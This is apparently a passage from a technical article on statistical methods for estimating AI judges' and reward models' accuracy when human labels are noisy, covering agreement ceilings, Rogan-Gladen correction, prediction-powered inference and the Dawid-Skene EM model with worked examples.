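Pooling also raises the ceiling when people give scores instead of preferences. A labeler's correlation with human scores can't be expected to exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. Reliability here is the expected correlation between two independent sets of human scores for the same items. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) put the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, which implies a ceiling of 0.37. Each image had 7.4 ratings on average, and the ceiling for correlation with the mean rating was 0.737.

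### Published ceilings for reward models and AI judges

Published ceilings for preference models are rare, and those that exist can be hard to interpret. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated designs. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues calculated two ceilings from these counts, 74.1% and 76.7%.

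The first is the average share of designers in the majority. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on this measure, even though nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. Leaving out the designer's own vote, and giving half credit when the other four tie, brings the figure down to about 60%. The preference model that Zhu and colleagues trained on this data scored 61.1%. That seems well short of a designer's level at 74.1%, but about equal to it at 60%. (The comparison is rough because a vote of five is a steadier target than a vote of four.)

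Their second ceiling assumes that a labeler is always right when the vote is 5–0 or 4–1 and guesses when it is 3–2. But a 3–2 vote can come from a population with a clear preference. If 70% of all designers prefer one design, it will win most of the 3–2 votes, so a labeler that picks it can do better than one that guesses. The vote counts imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs. By the formula above, no labeler could match one random designer on more than 70% of pairs, but the ceiling against a majority of five could be as high as 83%. Zhu and colleagues may therefore be too strict in treating any accuracy above 78% as a probable error.

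The same bias affects any estimate of the ceiling taken directly from a few votes. Small groups look more united than the population they come from because chance inflates the majority's share. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* identifies this problem and offers a correction. The average majority of 84% in the OpenAI pairs with several labels is also probably somewhat too high as an estimate of the ceiling. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that estimates of *s* from a person or a language model can be biased as well.

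Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on pairs of summaries from their smaller supervised model. It matched a rater 70.8% of the time, while two raters matched each other 68.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues describe the reward model as approaching the accuracy of a single human. But a rough estimate from these figures is that the ceiling on these pairs could be as high as 80%, and pooled raters reached 74.4%. The pooled raters also matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time, while two researchers matched each other only 73% of the time.

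*Judge's Verdict* (2025) treats human agreement as the level of a typical annotator rather than as an upper limit. Its human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and it counts an AI judge as human-like if the judge's kappa is within one standard deviation of that average. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816, so some were above the human average.

### The labeler that agrees most may not be the most accurate

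To reach the ceiling, a labeler has to choose the response most raters prefer in every pair. That labeler is perfectly accurate if the true label is defined as the majority preference, but will sometimes be wrong if the true label is defined by a written standard.

Suppose raters split 83 to 17 on each of 100 pairs. On 80 pairs, the majority prefers the summary that meets the standard. On the other 20, the majority prefers a fluent summary with a factual error that few people notice. One labeler always gives the majority's answer, and another always gives the true label.

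| Labeler | Accuracy | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always popular | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| Always correct | 100% | 70% | 75% |

Raters agree with one another 72% of the time, but they agree with the perfectly accurate labeler less often. That labeler falls further behind when the reference is a majority vote of three raters instead of a single rater, and its gap to the other labeler grows from 13 points to 17. This happens because voting cancels individual slips but reinforces mistakes that most raters make.

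The expert and crowd ratings of news summaries in SummEval, which were almost uncorrelated, are a real case of this kind. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated ceilings of about 0.91 for correlation with the crowd's average score on each of the four criteria. The experts' ceilings ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, though their second round of scoring probably raised these figures. Judged by their reliability, both groups provide a sound reference.

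A single crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' average scores correlated at no more than 0.07 with the whole crowd's. Anyone who chose a labeler by its agreement with the crowd would therefore prefer one more crowd worker to a panel of three experts. The scores of the largest AI judge that Narayanan tested correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but their agreement with the crowd stayed close to zero.

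The crowd's scores were almost unrelated to which of the 16 systems had written a summary, while the experts' scores did distinguish between systems. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, but a labeler that came close to the crowd's ceiling of 0.91 would be nearly useless to someone who wants to know which system writes better summaries.

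## Correcting AI-human agreement for human error

Researchers can measure how often two raters agree with each other (*a*) and how often an AI labeler agrees with a rater (*c*). If all raters are equally accurate and conditional independence holds, two equations give the accuracies *p* and *q* from those rates. Conditional independence also requires that no pair of responses is unusually hard for everyone.

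### Two equations for *p* and *q*

With only two possible labels, two raters match when both are right and also when both are wrong:

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The AI labeler matches a rater in the same two ways:

*c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Solving the first equation for *p* and the second for *q* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

*q* = (*c* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose two raters and an AI labeler label the same 1,000 pairs. The raters match each other on 680 pairs, and the AI labeler matches the first rater on 740. Then 2*a* − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the raters' accuracy *p* is 80%. The AI labeler's accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.6, or 90%. It disagrees with the first rater on 260 pairs, and the rater is wrong on 180 of them.

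The first equation has another solution, in which raters are right only 20% of the time and the AI labeler 10%. It fits the data equally well, so the method has to assume that raters do better than chance.

The formula for *p* also gives the upper limit on the agreement ceiling from the previous section, so *c* shouldn't exceed *p*, which is 80% here. If *c* had been 84%, the formula for *q* would have given 107%. A value above 100% means that an assumption is wrong or the sample is too small.

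### When *c* is higher than *a*

The two agreement rates have the same form. Rearranged, *a* is (2*p* − 1)*p* + (1 − *p*), and *c* is (2*p* − 1)*q* + (1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other leaves

*c* − *a* = (2*p* − 1)(*q* − *p*)

As long as raters beat chance, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so the AI labeler is more accurate than a typical rater exactly when it agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other. In the example, its 10-point advantage in accuracy produces only a 6-point advantage in agreement.

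Both rates have to come from the same pairs, and *c* has to come from single labels, not a majority vote. The rule is also slightly too lenient when raters differ in skill. If one rater is 90% accurate and the other 70%, an AI labeler can pass with an accuracy of about 77%, which is below the raters' average of 80%.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, *c* was 86.7% and *a* was 88.9%. The equations then give accuracies of about 92% for the AI judge and 94% for a rater. But only 90 responses had labels from two raters, so the difference between *c* and *a* has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and the AI judge could easily be more accurate than a rater.

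### How the correction enlarges sampling error

In the invented example, *c* has a 95% margin of error of ±2.7 points. Dividing by 2*p* − 1 = 0.6 enlarges this to ±4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from 85.5% to 94.5%.

That division treats *p* as known, but *p* is also an estimate. Accounting for its uncertainty barely changes the margin here, because both agreement rates use the first rater's labels. If that rater makes more errors than usual in the sample, *a* and *c* both fall, and their effects on *q* partly cancel. If *a* were measured on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the margin would be ±5.6 points.

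The enlargement is much larger when raters agree less. In every row of the next table, the AI labeler is 90% accurate and all three labelers labeled the same 1,000 pairs.

| *a* | *p* | *c* | Margin for *c* | Margin for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | 82% | ±2.4 | ±2.8 |
| 68% | 80% | 74% | ±2.7 | ±4.5 |
| 58% | 70% | 66% | ±2.9 | ±8.9 |
| 52% | 60% | 58% | ±3.1 | ±32 |

An error in the estimate of *p* also causes an error in the estimate of *q*, in the opposite direction. If the raters in the example were really 85% accurate, the same *c* of 74% would imply that the AI labeler is 84% accurate. If they were 75% accurate, the AI labeler's implied accuracy would be 98%.

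### The same formula in disease testing

Epidemiologists have long used an equation like the one for *q*. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Suppose 5% of people are ill, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% (it detects 90% of ill people) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of healthy people). Then 4.5% of the population are true positives and 9.5% are false positives, so 14% test positive. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true figure:

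prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 5%.

To get the equation for *q*, let "ill" mean that the AI label is correct and "positive" mean that it matches the rater's label. A correct AI label matches with probability *p*, and an incorrect one fails to match with probability *p*, so sensitivity and specificity are both *p*. Prevalence is the AI labeler's accuracy.

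*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when a test is as likely to come back positive for healthy people as for ill ones, because the denominator is then zero. The same happens here when a rater guesses. The correction can also return impossible values, like the 107% above. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that a prevalence below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

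*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate a model's accuracy against human labels from its accuracy against AI-generated labels and how often the two kinds of label match. If they match only half the time, the estimate is 50% whatever the model's accuracy against the AI labels. The paper attributes 19% of the disagreements between human and AI evaluators to a person misreading the text and 17% to the AI misreading it.

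### Methods that treat human labels as the truth

Most recent work on correcting AI judges aims to remove the judge's errors from something the judge is used to measure, such as one model's win rate against another, rather than to estimate the judge's own accuracy.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the AI judge like the medical test. They estimate its sensitivity and specificity on a small calibration set with human labels, then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to its labels on a much larger set. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. Across 100 random splits of the data, the correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. But they measured that error against the human votes, assuming that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure settles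 their disagreements.

A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption can matter. Suppose model A's response is truly better than model B's on 60% of prompts. An AI judge is right 90% of the time and people are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The judge then prefers A on 58% of prompts (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and people prefer A on 56%. Correcting the judge's labels to match the human ones moves the estimate from 58% to 56%, further from the true 60%.

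Prediction-powered inference would also give 56%. It combines many AI labels with a few human ones:

estimate = AI average on the large set − average of (AI label − human label) on the small set

Suppose the AI judge prefers A on 58% of 10,000 prompts. On 500 other prompts labeled by both people and the judge, the judge prefers A on 57% and people on 55%. The judge is 2 points too favorable to A on the small set, so the estimate for the large set is 58 − 2, or 56%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a tunable weight on the AI labels. At a weight of zero, the estimate is the average of the human labels. For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average for what people would have chosen, even if the AI labels are biased. A well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction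 Powered Inference* (2026) describes the small set's labels as "gold-standard", but ordinary preference votes do not meet that standard.

Weighted prediction-powered inference was more precise than Rogan-Gladen when Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The average 90% confidence interval was 27 to 30 points wide with weighted prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The AI judges were not much better than chance at predicting the votes, so the Rogan-Gladen formula divided by a small number, which widened its intervals.

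Rogan-Gladen can still be the safer choice if the share of correct responses differs between the calibration and test sets. In simulations, Lee, Zeng and colleagues varied this share from 25% to 75% in the calibration set while keeping it at 50% in the test set. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but Rogan-Gladen did not. Rogan-Gladen works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they weren't. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (zero for a judge that guesses) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Reusing one model's calibration for the other produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

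Developers could also skip the AI judge and use the same human labels to measure the win rate directly. The formulas of Lee, Zeng and colleagues imply that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can give a more precise estimate than direct measurement only if it matches human labels at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, and noise in the votes may be part of the reason. If people agree with each other 72% of the time, for example, even a perfectly accurate judge would match their votes at most 83% of the time, so it could fail this test.

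### Correcting the human labels as well

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, added human error as a further layer of measurement in October 2026. Let θ be the true share of correct responses and *r* the share that people mark as correct. People accept a correct response with probability *s* and an incorrect one with probability *f*, so

*r* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

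In the case above, people prefer model A on 56% of prompts, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. The formula gives the true win rate, (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60%. The margin of error again grows by a factor of 1 / 0.6.

Choi and colleagues estimate *s* and *f* from a sample with known correct answers. If that sample is small, collecting more ordinary human labels eventually stops helping, because the raters' error rates remain uncertain. With one label per response and no information about the raters, θ generally can't be determined. The two-equation correction uses a second rater's label instead of known answers, but it must assume that raters are equally accurate and err independently. Choi and colleagues must also assume that the AI judge's errors are independent of the raters' in order to recover the judge's own error rates. They haven't tested this part of their method, since all their experiments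 use multiple-choice questions with known answers.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, don't assume that the AI model and the human raters make independent mistakes, because they use both sets of labels only to predict an adjudicator's label. The AI model scores every item, raters label a random sample, and the adjudicator decides a random part of that sample. A statistical model then predicts the adjudicator's label from the AI score and the human labels, and its errors are measured on the adjudicated items. If one item in four goes to the adjudicator, each prediction error counts four times. Every item in the sample needs some chance of adjudication, including those on which the raters agree. In simulations and in a test based on Wikipedia comments, the estimates had 10–17% less error than estimates from the adjudicated labels alone.

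*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) presents another method, which uses several possibly wrong human labels per item but needs assumptions that a study's design can't guarantee.

| Method | Human labels it needs | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Two-equation correction | Two per pair | Mistakes that raters share with each other or with the AI labeler |
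| Rogan-Gladen with human labels as truth | One per item in a calibration set | All human mistakes |
| Prediction-powered inference | One per item in a random sample | All human mistakes |
| Choi and colleagues | As above, plus a sample with known answers | Mistakes in the "known" answers, and mistakes that raters share with the AI judge |
| Chew and Williams | A random sample, part of it adjudicated | The adjudicator's mistakes |

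None of these methods can show that the raters are judging the right thing, and neither can correcting a correlation for noise by dividing it by its ceiling. In Narayanan's SummEval results for coherence, this correction raises the largest AI judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03, but it can't show which panel to trust.

### Bounds from weaker assumptions

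Xu and colleagues put an upper bound on average human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy, rather than trying to estimate *p* and *q* exactly. If the model's lower bound is above the human upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

Average human agreement, *a*, sets an upper bound on a rater's accuracy, *p*. Two raters who are both right always agree, so *a* is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, so this probability is at least *p*². Therefore *p* ≤ √*a*. If raters agree 68% of the time, a rater can be at most 82% accurate.

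This bound holds for any number of possible labels. With only two labels, raters who are both wrong also agree, so the same assumption gives a tighter bound. If the raters are equally accurate, *p* can't exceed (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2, which is the two-equation estimate. The two-equation correction therefore overestimates raters' accuracy when they tend to make the same mistakes.

The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the pooled human labels, such as a majority vote. The assumption is that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong label. For preference labels, this means that the AI labeler has to be right on more than half of the pairs that the majority gets wrong. Then

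accuracy − agreement = share of pairs the majority gets wrong × (share of those the AI labeler gets right − share it gets wrong)

If the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs and the AI labeler is right on 70% of those, its accuracy is 4 points higher than its agreement with the majority.

The test can miss a model that is more accurate than the raters. In the invented example, raters were 80% accurate and the AI labeler 90%. If their errors were independent, the labeler would match a majority of three raters on 81.7% of pairs, just short of the 82.5% needed. It would match a majority of five on 85.4% and pass. With the tighter bound of 80%, three raters would be enough for it to pass.

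### Counting shapes and classifying text

To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues made two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 images, each with 20 to 40 colored objects, and picked the most common of three colors. In another 100 images, they picked the most common of five shapes. One color image had 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow, so mistakes were easy to make. Workers were right 83.6% of the time on color and 54.2% on shape.

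The first assumption held, though not by much. When one worker was right, another was right 85.0% of the time on color and 58.6% on shape. For the second assumption, Xu and colleagues trained a weak and a strong image model for each task. On the images that people got wrong, both color models were always right, while the strong shape model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. The shape figures are consistent with 17 and 11 correct out of 19 images, so the weak model's result could easily be chance. The strong models' lower bounds exceeded the human upper bounds once there were more than four workers for color and more than six for shape.

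This was a favorable test of the second assumption because the image models learned from computer-generated images with correct labels, so they had little chance to learn human mistakes. But AI labelers learn from human-written text, and often from human preferences too.

Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to published results on two text-classification tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives two versions of the human bound. The higher one counts each annotator as agreeing with themselves, and the lower one leaves that out. The last column gives a guaranteed minimum probability that the model beats the average annotator, calculated with the lower of the two human bounds.

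| Task | Human upper bound | Model | Match with pooled labels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% or 96.0% | BERT-large (2019) | 94.9% | None |
| | | StructBERT (2020) | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentence pairs, three classes | 87.9% or 90.4% | Pretrained transformer (2018) | 89.9% | 93% |
| | | SemBERT (2020) | 91.9% | 99.99% |

On a harder, five-class version of the sentiment task, the best model matched the pooled labels 59.1% of the time, and the lower human bound was 66.0%.

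These results were early evidence that models might beat typical annotators at classifying text. But the confidence figures account only for sampling error and depend on both assumptions being true. The second assumption was more doubtful here than in the image tests, because these models were trained on human labels collected in the same way as the test labels. A model that learns its annotators' habits will match their pooled labels even where those labels are wrong.

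The lower bound fails when that happens often enough. In the previous section, the labeler that always gave the popular answer matched a majority of three raters on 92% of pairs but was 80% accurate. Treating its agreement rate as a lower bound would have overstated its accuracy by 12 points. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trustworthy labels to check the assumptions. Only pairs that the majority gets wrong can test the second assumption, so if the majority is wrong 10% of the time, 200 carefully checked pairs provide about 20 useful cases.

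## The Dawid-Skene model: estimating truth and rater errors together

The two-equation correction assumes that all raters are equally accurate, and the bounds of Xu and colleagues apply only to the average rater. But raters differ in skill and in the kinds of mistakes they make. A latent-truth model treats the true label as unobserved and estimates it together with each rater's error rates. The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the correct entries.

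### Label frequencies and confusion matrices

In their medical example, five anaesthetists read a form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the full table. All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients.

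The model has two sets of parameters. The first is the label frequencies, which are the shares of items that truly belong in each category. The second is a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability that the rater reports each possible label, given the true label. With four categories, a confusion matrix contains 12 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each row must add up to 1. With preference labels, it contains two, the rater's accuracy when A is the better response and the rater's accuracy when B is.

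Those two numbers can be very different. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and on another 789 only the fifth dentist reported decay. The fitted model showed differences that a single accuracy for each dentist would have hidden. By its estimates, the first four dentists were very good at recognizing healthy teeth but less good at detecting decay, while the fifth was much better at detecting decay than at recognizing healthy teeth.

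If π is the share of pairs on which A is the true label, the probability of the labels that a pair received is

π × (product of each rater's probability of giving that label when A is true) + (1 − π) × (the same product when B is true)

The products rely on conditional independence. Multiplying this quantity over all pairs gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset for a given set of parameters. The maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that make this probability as large as possible.

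### One round of the EM algorithm

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, because neither the true labels nor the raters' error rates are known. It estimates each rater's error rates by counting their errors against that guess, then uses those rates to work out how likely each label is to be the true one. It then repeats both steps, using these probabilities in place of the guess.

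Suppose three raters label eight pairs. The last two columns give the estimated probability that A is the true label.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 98.5% |
| 2 | A | A | A | 100% | 98.5% |
| 3 | A | A | B | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | A | B | A | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | B | B | B | 0% | 1.5% |
| 6 | B | B | B | 0% | 1.5% |
| 7 | B | B | A | 33% | 12% |
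| 8 | A | B | B | 33% | 25% |

The starting values are the shares of raters who chose A. They add up to 4 out of a possible 8, so the first estimate of π is 50%.

The M-step (maximization) estimates the confusion matrices by counting each pair partly as an A and partly as a B. Rater 1 chose A on pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, whose starting values add up to 3.67. Dividing by 4, the sum of the starting values over all pairs, gives a 92% chance that rater 1 chooses A when A is true. The remaining 1.33 of those five pairs counts toward B. Dividing it by the total for B, which is also 4, gives a 33% chance that rater 1 chooses A when B is true.

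| Rater | Chooses A when A is true | Chooses A when B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/12 (92%) | 4/12 (33%) |
| 2 | 8/12 (67%) | 1/12 (8%) |
| 3 | 9/12 (75%) | 3/12 (25%) |

The E-step (expectation) uses these rates to update the probability that A is true for each pair. On pair 3, the raters chose A, A and B. The probability of those labels is 11/12 × 8/12 × 3/12 = 0.153 if A is true and 4/12 × 1/12 × 9/12 = 0.021 if B is true. Because π is 50%, the updated probability that A is true is 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.021), or 88%.

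Pairs 3 and 4 each had two votes for A, but they no longer have the same probability. On pair 3, one of the votes for A came from rater 2, who rarely chooses A wrongly. On pair 4, the votes of raters 1 and 2 cancel out because rater 1 leans toward A exactly as much as rater 2 leans toward B, so the only vote that still affects the estimate is from rater 3, who is right 75% of the time.

### Overconfident estimates and priors

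If we repeat the two steps until the numbers stop changing, the estimated probability that rater 1 recognizes a true A reaches 1, as does the probability that rater 2 recognizes a true B. Every pair except 4 and 8 also gets a probability of 0 or 1. These estimates exactly reproduce the share of every combination of labels, but eight pairs are too few to justify that much certainty. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

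In the anaesthetists' data, patient 36 received four 3s and three 4s, but Dawid and Skene's estimates put the patient in category 4 with a probability of 1.00. Swartz and colleagues added a prior, an assumption about how plausible different error rates are before anyone looks at the data. With a weak prior centered on raters being right about 83% of the time, the patient had a 96% chance of being in category 3. With other priors, that chance fell as low as 60%. Swartz and colleagues suspect that EM had failed to find the best solution. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, a set of estimates that no small change would improve.

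Most of the medical results don't depend on such details. Pullin and colleagues refitted the data with their own prior and found little uncertainty about 40 of the 45 patients. They estimated that about 38% of patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. Most errors were one step on the scale. (The model treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings as separate evidence, so if that person misread a form in the same way each time, the mistake counted three times.)

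The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software acts roughly like eight earlier ratings for each possible true label, 60% of them correct. A rater who then got ten out of ten right would have an estimated accuracy of about 82% instead of 100%. After a thousand ratings, the prior would hardly matter.

### Why two raters are not enough

With two raters and two labels, each pair has one of four outcomes: AA, AB, BA or BB. Their shares add up to 1, so the data provide three independent quantities. But the model has five unknowns: π and two error rates for each rater. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the general count, which is 2^*R* − 1 independent quantities and 2*R* + 1 unknowns for *R* raters.

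| Labelers | Observable quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value under the model's assumptions. Two raters' accuracies are not identifiable. If they agree on 70% of pairs, one could be 90% accurate and the other 75%, or one could be perfect and the other 70%, and labeling more pairs would not tell us which. Three raters are enough if none of them is guessing and we can rule out the flipped solution described below. But three raters' labels give us only seven quantities to estimate seven unknowns, so we usually can't use the data to check whether conditional independence holds.

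Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two labelers. Their method requires two groups of items with different label frequencies, and each labeler must have the same error rates in both groups. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 3% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. The tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%, in a separate check on 362 patients with proven tuberculosis.

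The same approach could work with summaries if A always meant the human-written one. The human-written summary might be better than a weak model's on 90% of pairs and better than a strong model's on 50%. But the pairs with the strong model would probably also be harder to judge, in which case the raters' error rates would differ between the two groups.

### Accuracies from three agreement rates

If each labeler is equally accurate on pairs where A is better and on pairs where B is, three agreement rates are enough to calculate three accuracies by hand. With accuracies of *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two raters, the earlier formula for agreement becomes

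agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Now define *r* as 2 × agreement − 1. Substituting and rearranging gives

*r*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The same holds for each rater and the AI labeler, which we number 3:

*r*₁₃ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*q* − 1)

*r*₂₃ = (2*p*₂ − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If we multiply the two equations that contain *p*₁ and divide by the one that doesn't, everything cancels except (2*p*₁ − 1)². Therefore

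*p*₁ = (1 + √(*r*₁₂*r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃)) / 2

and the other two accuracies follow in the same way.

Suppose the two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and the AI labeler agrees with rater 1 on 74% and with rater 2 on 78%. The corresponding values of *r* are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56.

| Labeler | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (1 + √(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.56)) / 2 | 79% |
| Rater 2 | (1 + √(0.40 × 0.56 / 0.48)) / 2 | 84% |
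| AI labeler | (1 + √(0.48 × 0.56 / 0.40)) / 2 | 91% |

The two-equation correction from the previous section would give the AI labeler an accuracy of 88% if we scored it against rater 1 and 94% against rater 2. The three-labeler formula removes that discrepancy by allowing the raters to differ in accuracy.

It also shows how far to trust each label. When both raters disagree with the AI labeler, which happens on about 9% of pairs, the raters are right two-thirds of the time. When the raters disagree with each other, the AI labeler is more likely to be right than the rater it contradicts.

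With 1,000 pairs labeled by all three, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for each accuracy. With 200 pairs, it is nearly 7 points for the AI labeler. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the human raters had agreed on only 60% of pairs and the other two agreement rates had stayed the same, the AI labeler's estimated accuracy would have been 108%. Anything that lowers agreement between the human raters without changing the AI labeler's agreement with them inflates the estimate of the AI labeler's accuracy.

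Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, give the same formula in terms of error rates and add a method for calculating confidence intervals. They tested the method on three real datasets in which workers' errors were not independent, because everyone made more mistakes on hard items. In one, 19 online workers judged whether 48 pairs of sports photos showed the same person. For randomly chosen trios of workers, the intervals contained a worker's actual error rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. In another, where students graded 388 assignments, the intervals were somewhat too narrow at confidence levels below 70%. These results are encouraging, but the intervals from 48 items are wide enough that a sizable bias could go unnoticed.

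### The flipped solution

As in the two-equation correction, the square root could also be negative. In the example above, accuracies of 21%, 16% and 9% would produce the same agreement rates as 79%, 84% and 91%. If the true label on every pair were the opposite of what we supposed, correct labels would become errors and vice versa, but nobody's labels would change. Hui and Walter show that the full model has the same problem, because replacing π with 1 − π and swapping each labeler's error rates accordingly leaves the likelihood unchanged. With four categories, as in the anaesthetists' ratings, there are 24 ways to rename the true categories without changing the likelihood.

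The analyst can't determine which version is right by collecting more data, so they again have to assume that labelers do better than chance, at least on average. They can still find that one labeler is worse than chance, as long as the others are good enough.

*Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (Li, Yu and Zhou, 2013) simulated what happens when the assumption is wrong. Eleven workers each labeled about four fifths of 300 items. When the workers' average accuracy was above 50%, EM recovered the true labels almost as well as a method that was given every worker's accuracy. When it was below 50%, EM got nearly every label wrong, while that method reversed the workers' answers and got nearly every label right.

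Raters who follow instructions are unlikely to do worse than chance overall, but they could on a particular kind of pair, such as one where the better-written summary contains an error that few people notice. A model fitted only to those pairs would label the summaries most raters preferred as correct and estimate low accuracies for the careful raters.

### Response order, overlap and starting values

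If the choice of which response to call A is made at random for each pair before fitting the model, A is the true label on about half the pairs. If each labeler also sees the two responses in a fresh random order, a tendency to favor whichever comes first becomes random error. A single accuracy per labeler is then enough, and the three-labeler formula applies.

But randomly naming the responses A and B also hides other biases. If A always means the longer response, the confusion matrix shows how often a labeler is right when the longer response is better and how often when the shorter one is better. Similarly, A can always mean the response from a particular model, to check whether an AI labeler favors that model. Both approaches require estimating a second error rate for every labeler.

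Two raters often have few items in common. Li and colleagues used a dataset in which 164 workers labeled 800 pairs of sentences, with ten labels per pair. The average worker labeled about 6% of the pairs. If workers had chosen pairs at random, two workers would have shared only about three, far too few to estimate their agreement. The Dawid-Skene model can combine many such small overlaps, because each item's likelihood depends only on the labels that item received. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes extending the model to incomplete ratings as relatively straightforward.

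The three-labeler formula has a similar advantage. It uses only agreement between two labelers at a time, so the three agreement rates can come from different sets of pairs, as long as the sets are equally hard. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends this to large groups. To assess one labeler, the method divides the others into groups of two, adds the labeler to each group, and applies the three-labeler formula to each resulting trio.

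If the two items in a pair are named at random, a single label on that pair gives no information about any rater's accuracy, and most pairs in OpenAI's Reddit data have only one label. When raters have few labels each, an analyst can use a hierarchical version of the model, which pulls each rater's error rates toward the group's. If the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, the analyst has to assume that all raters have the same error rates.

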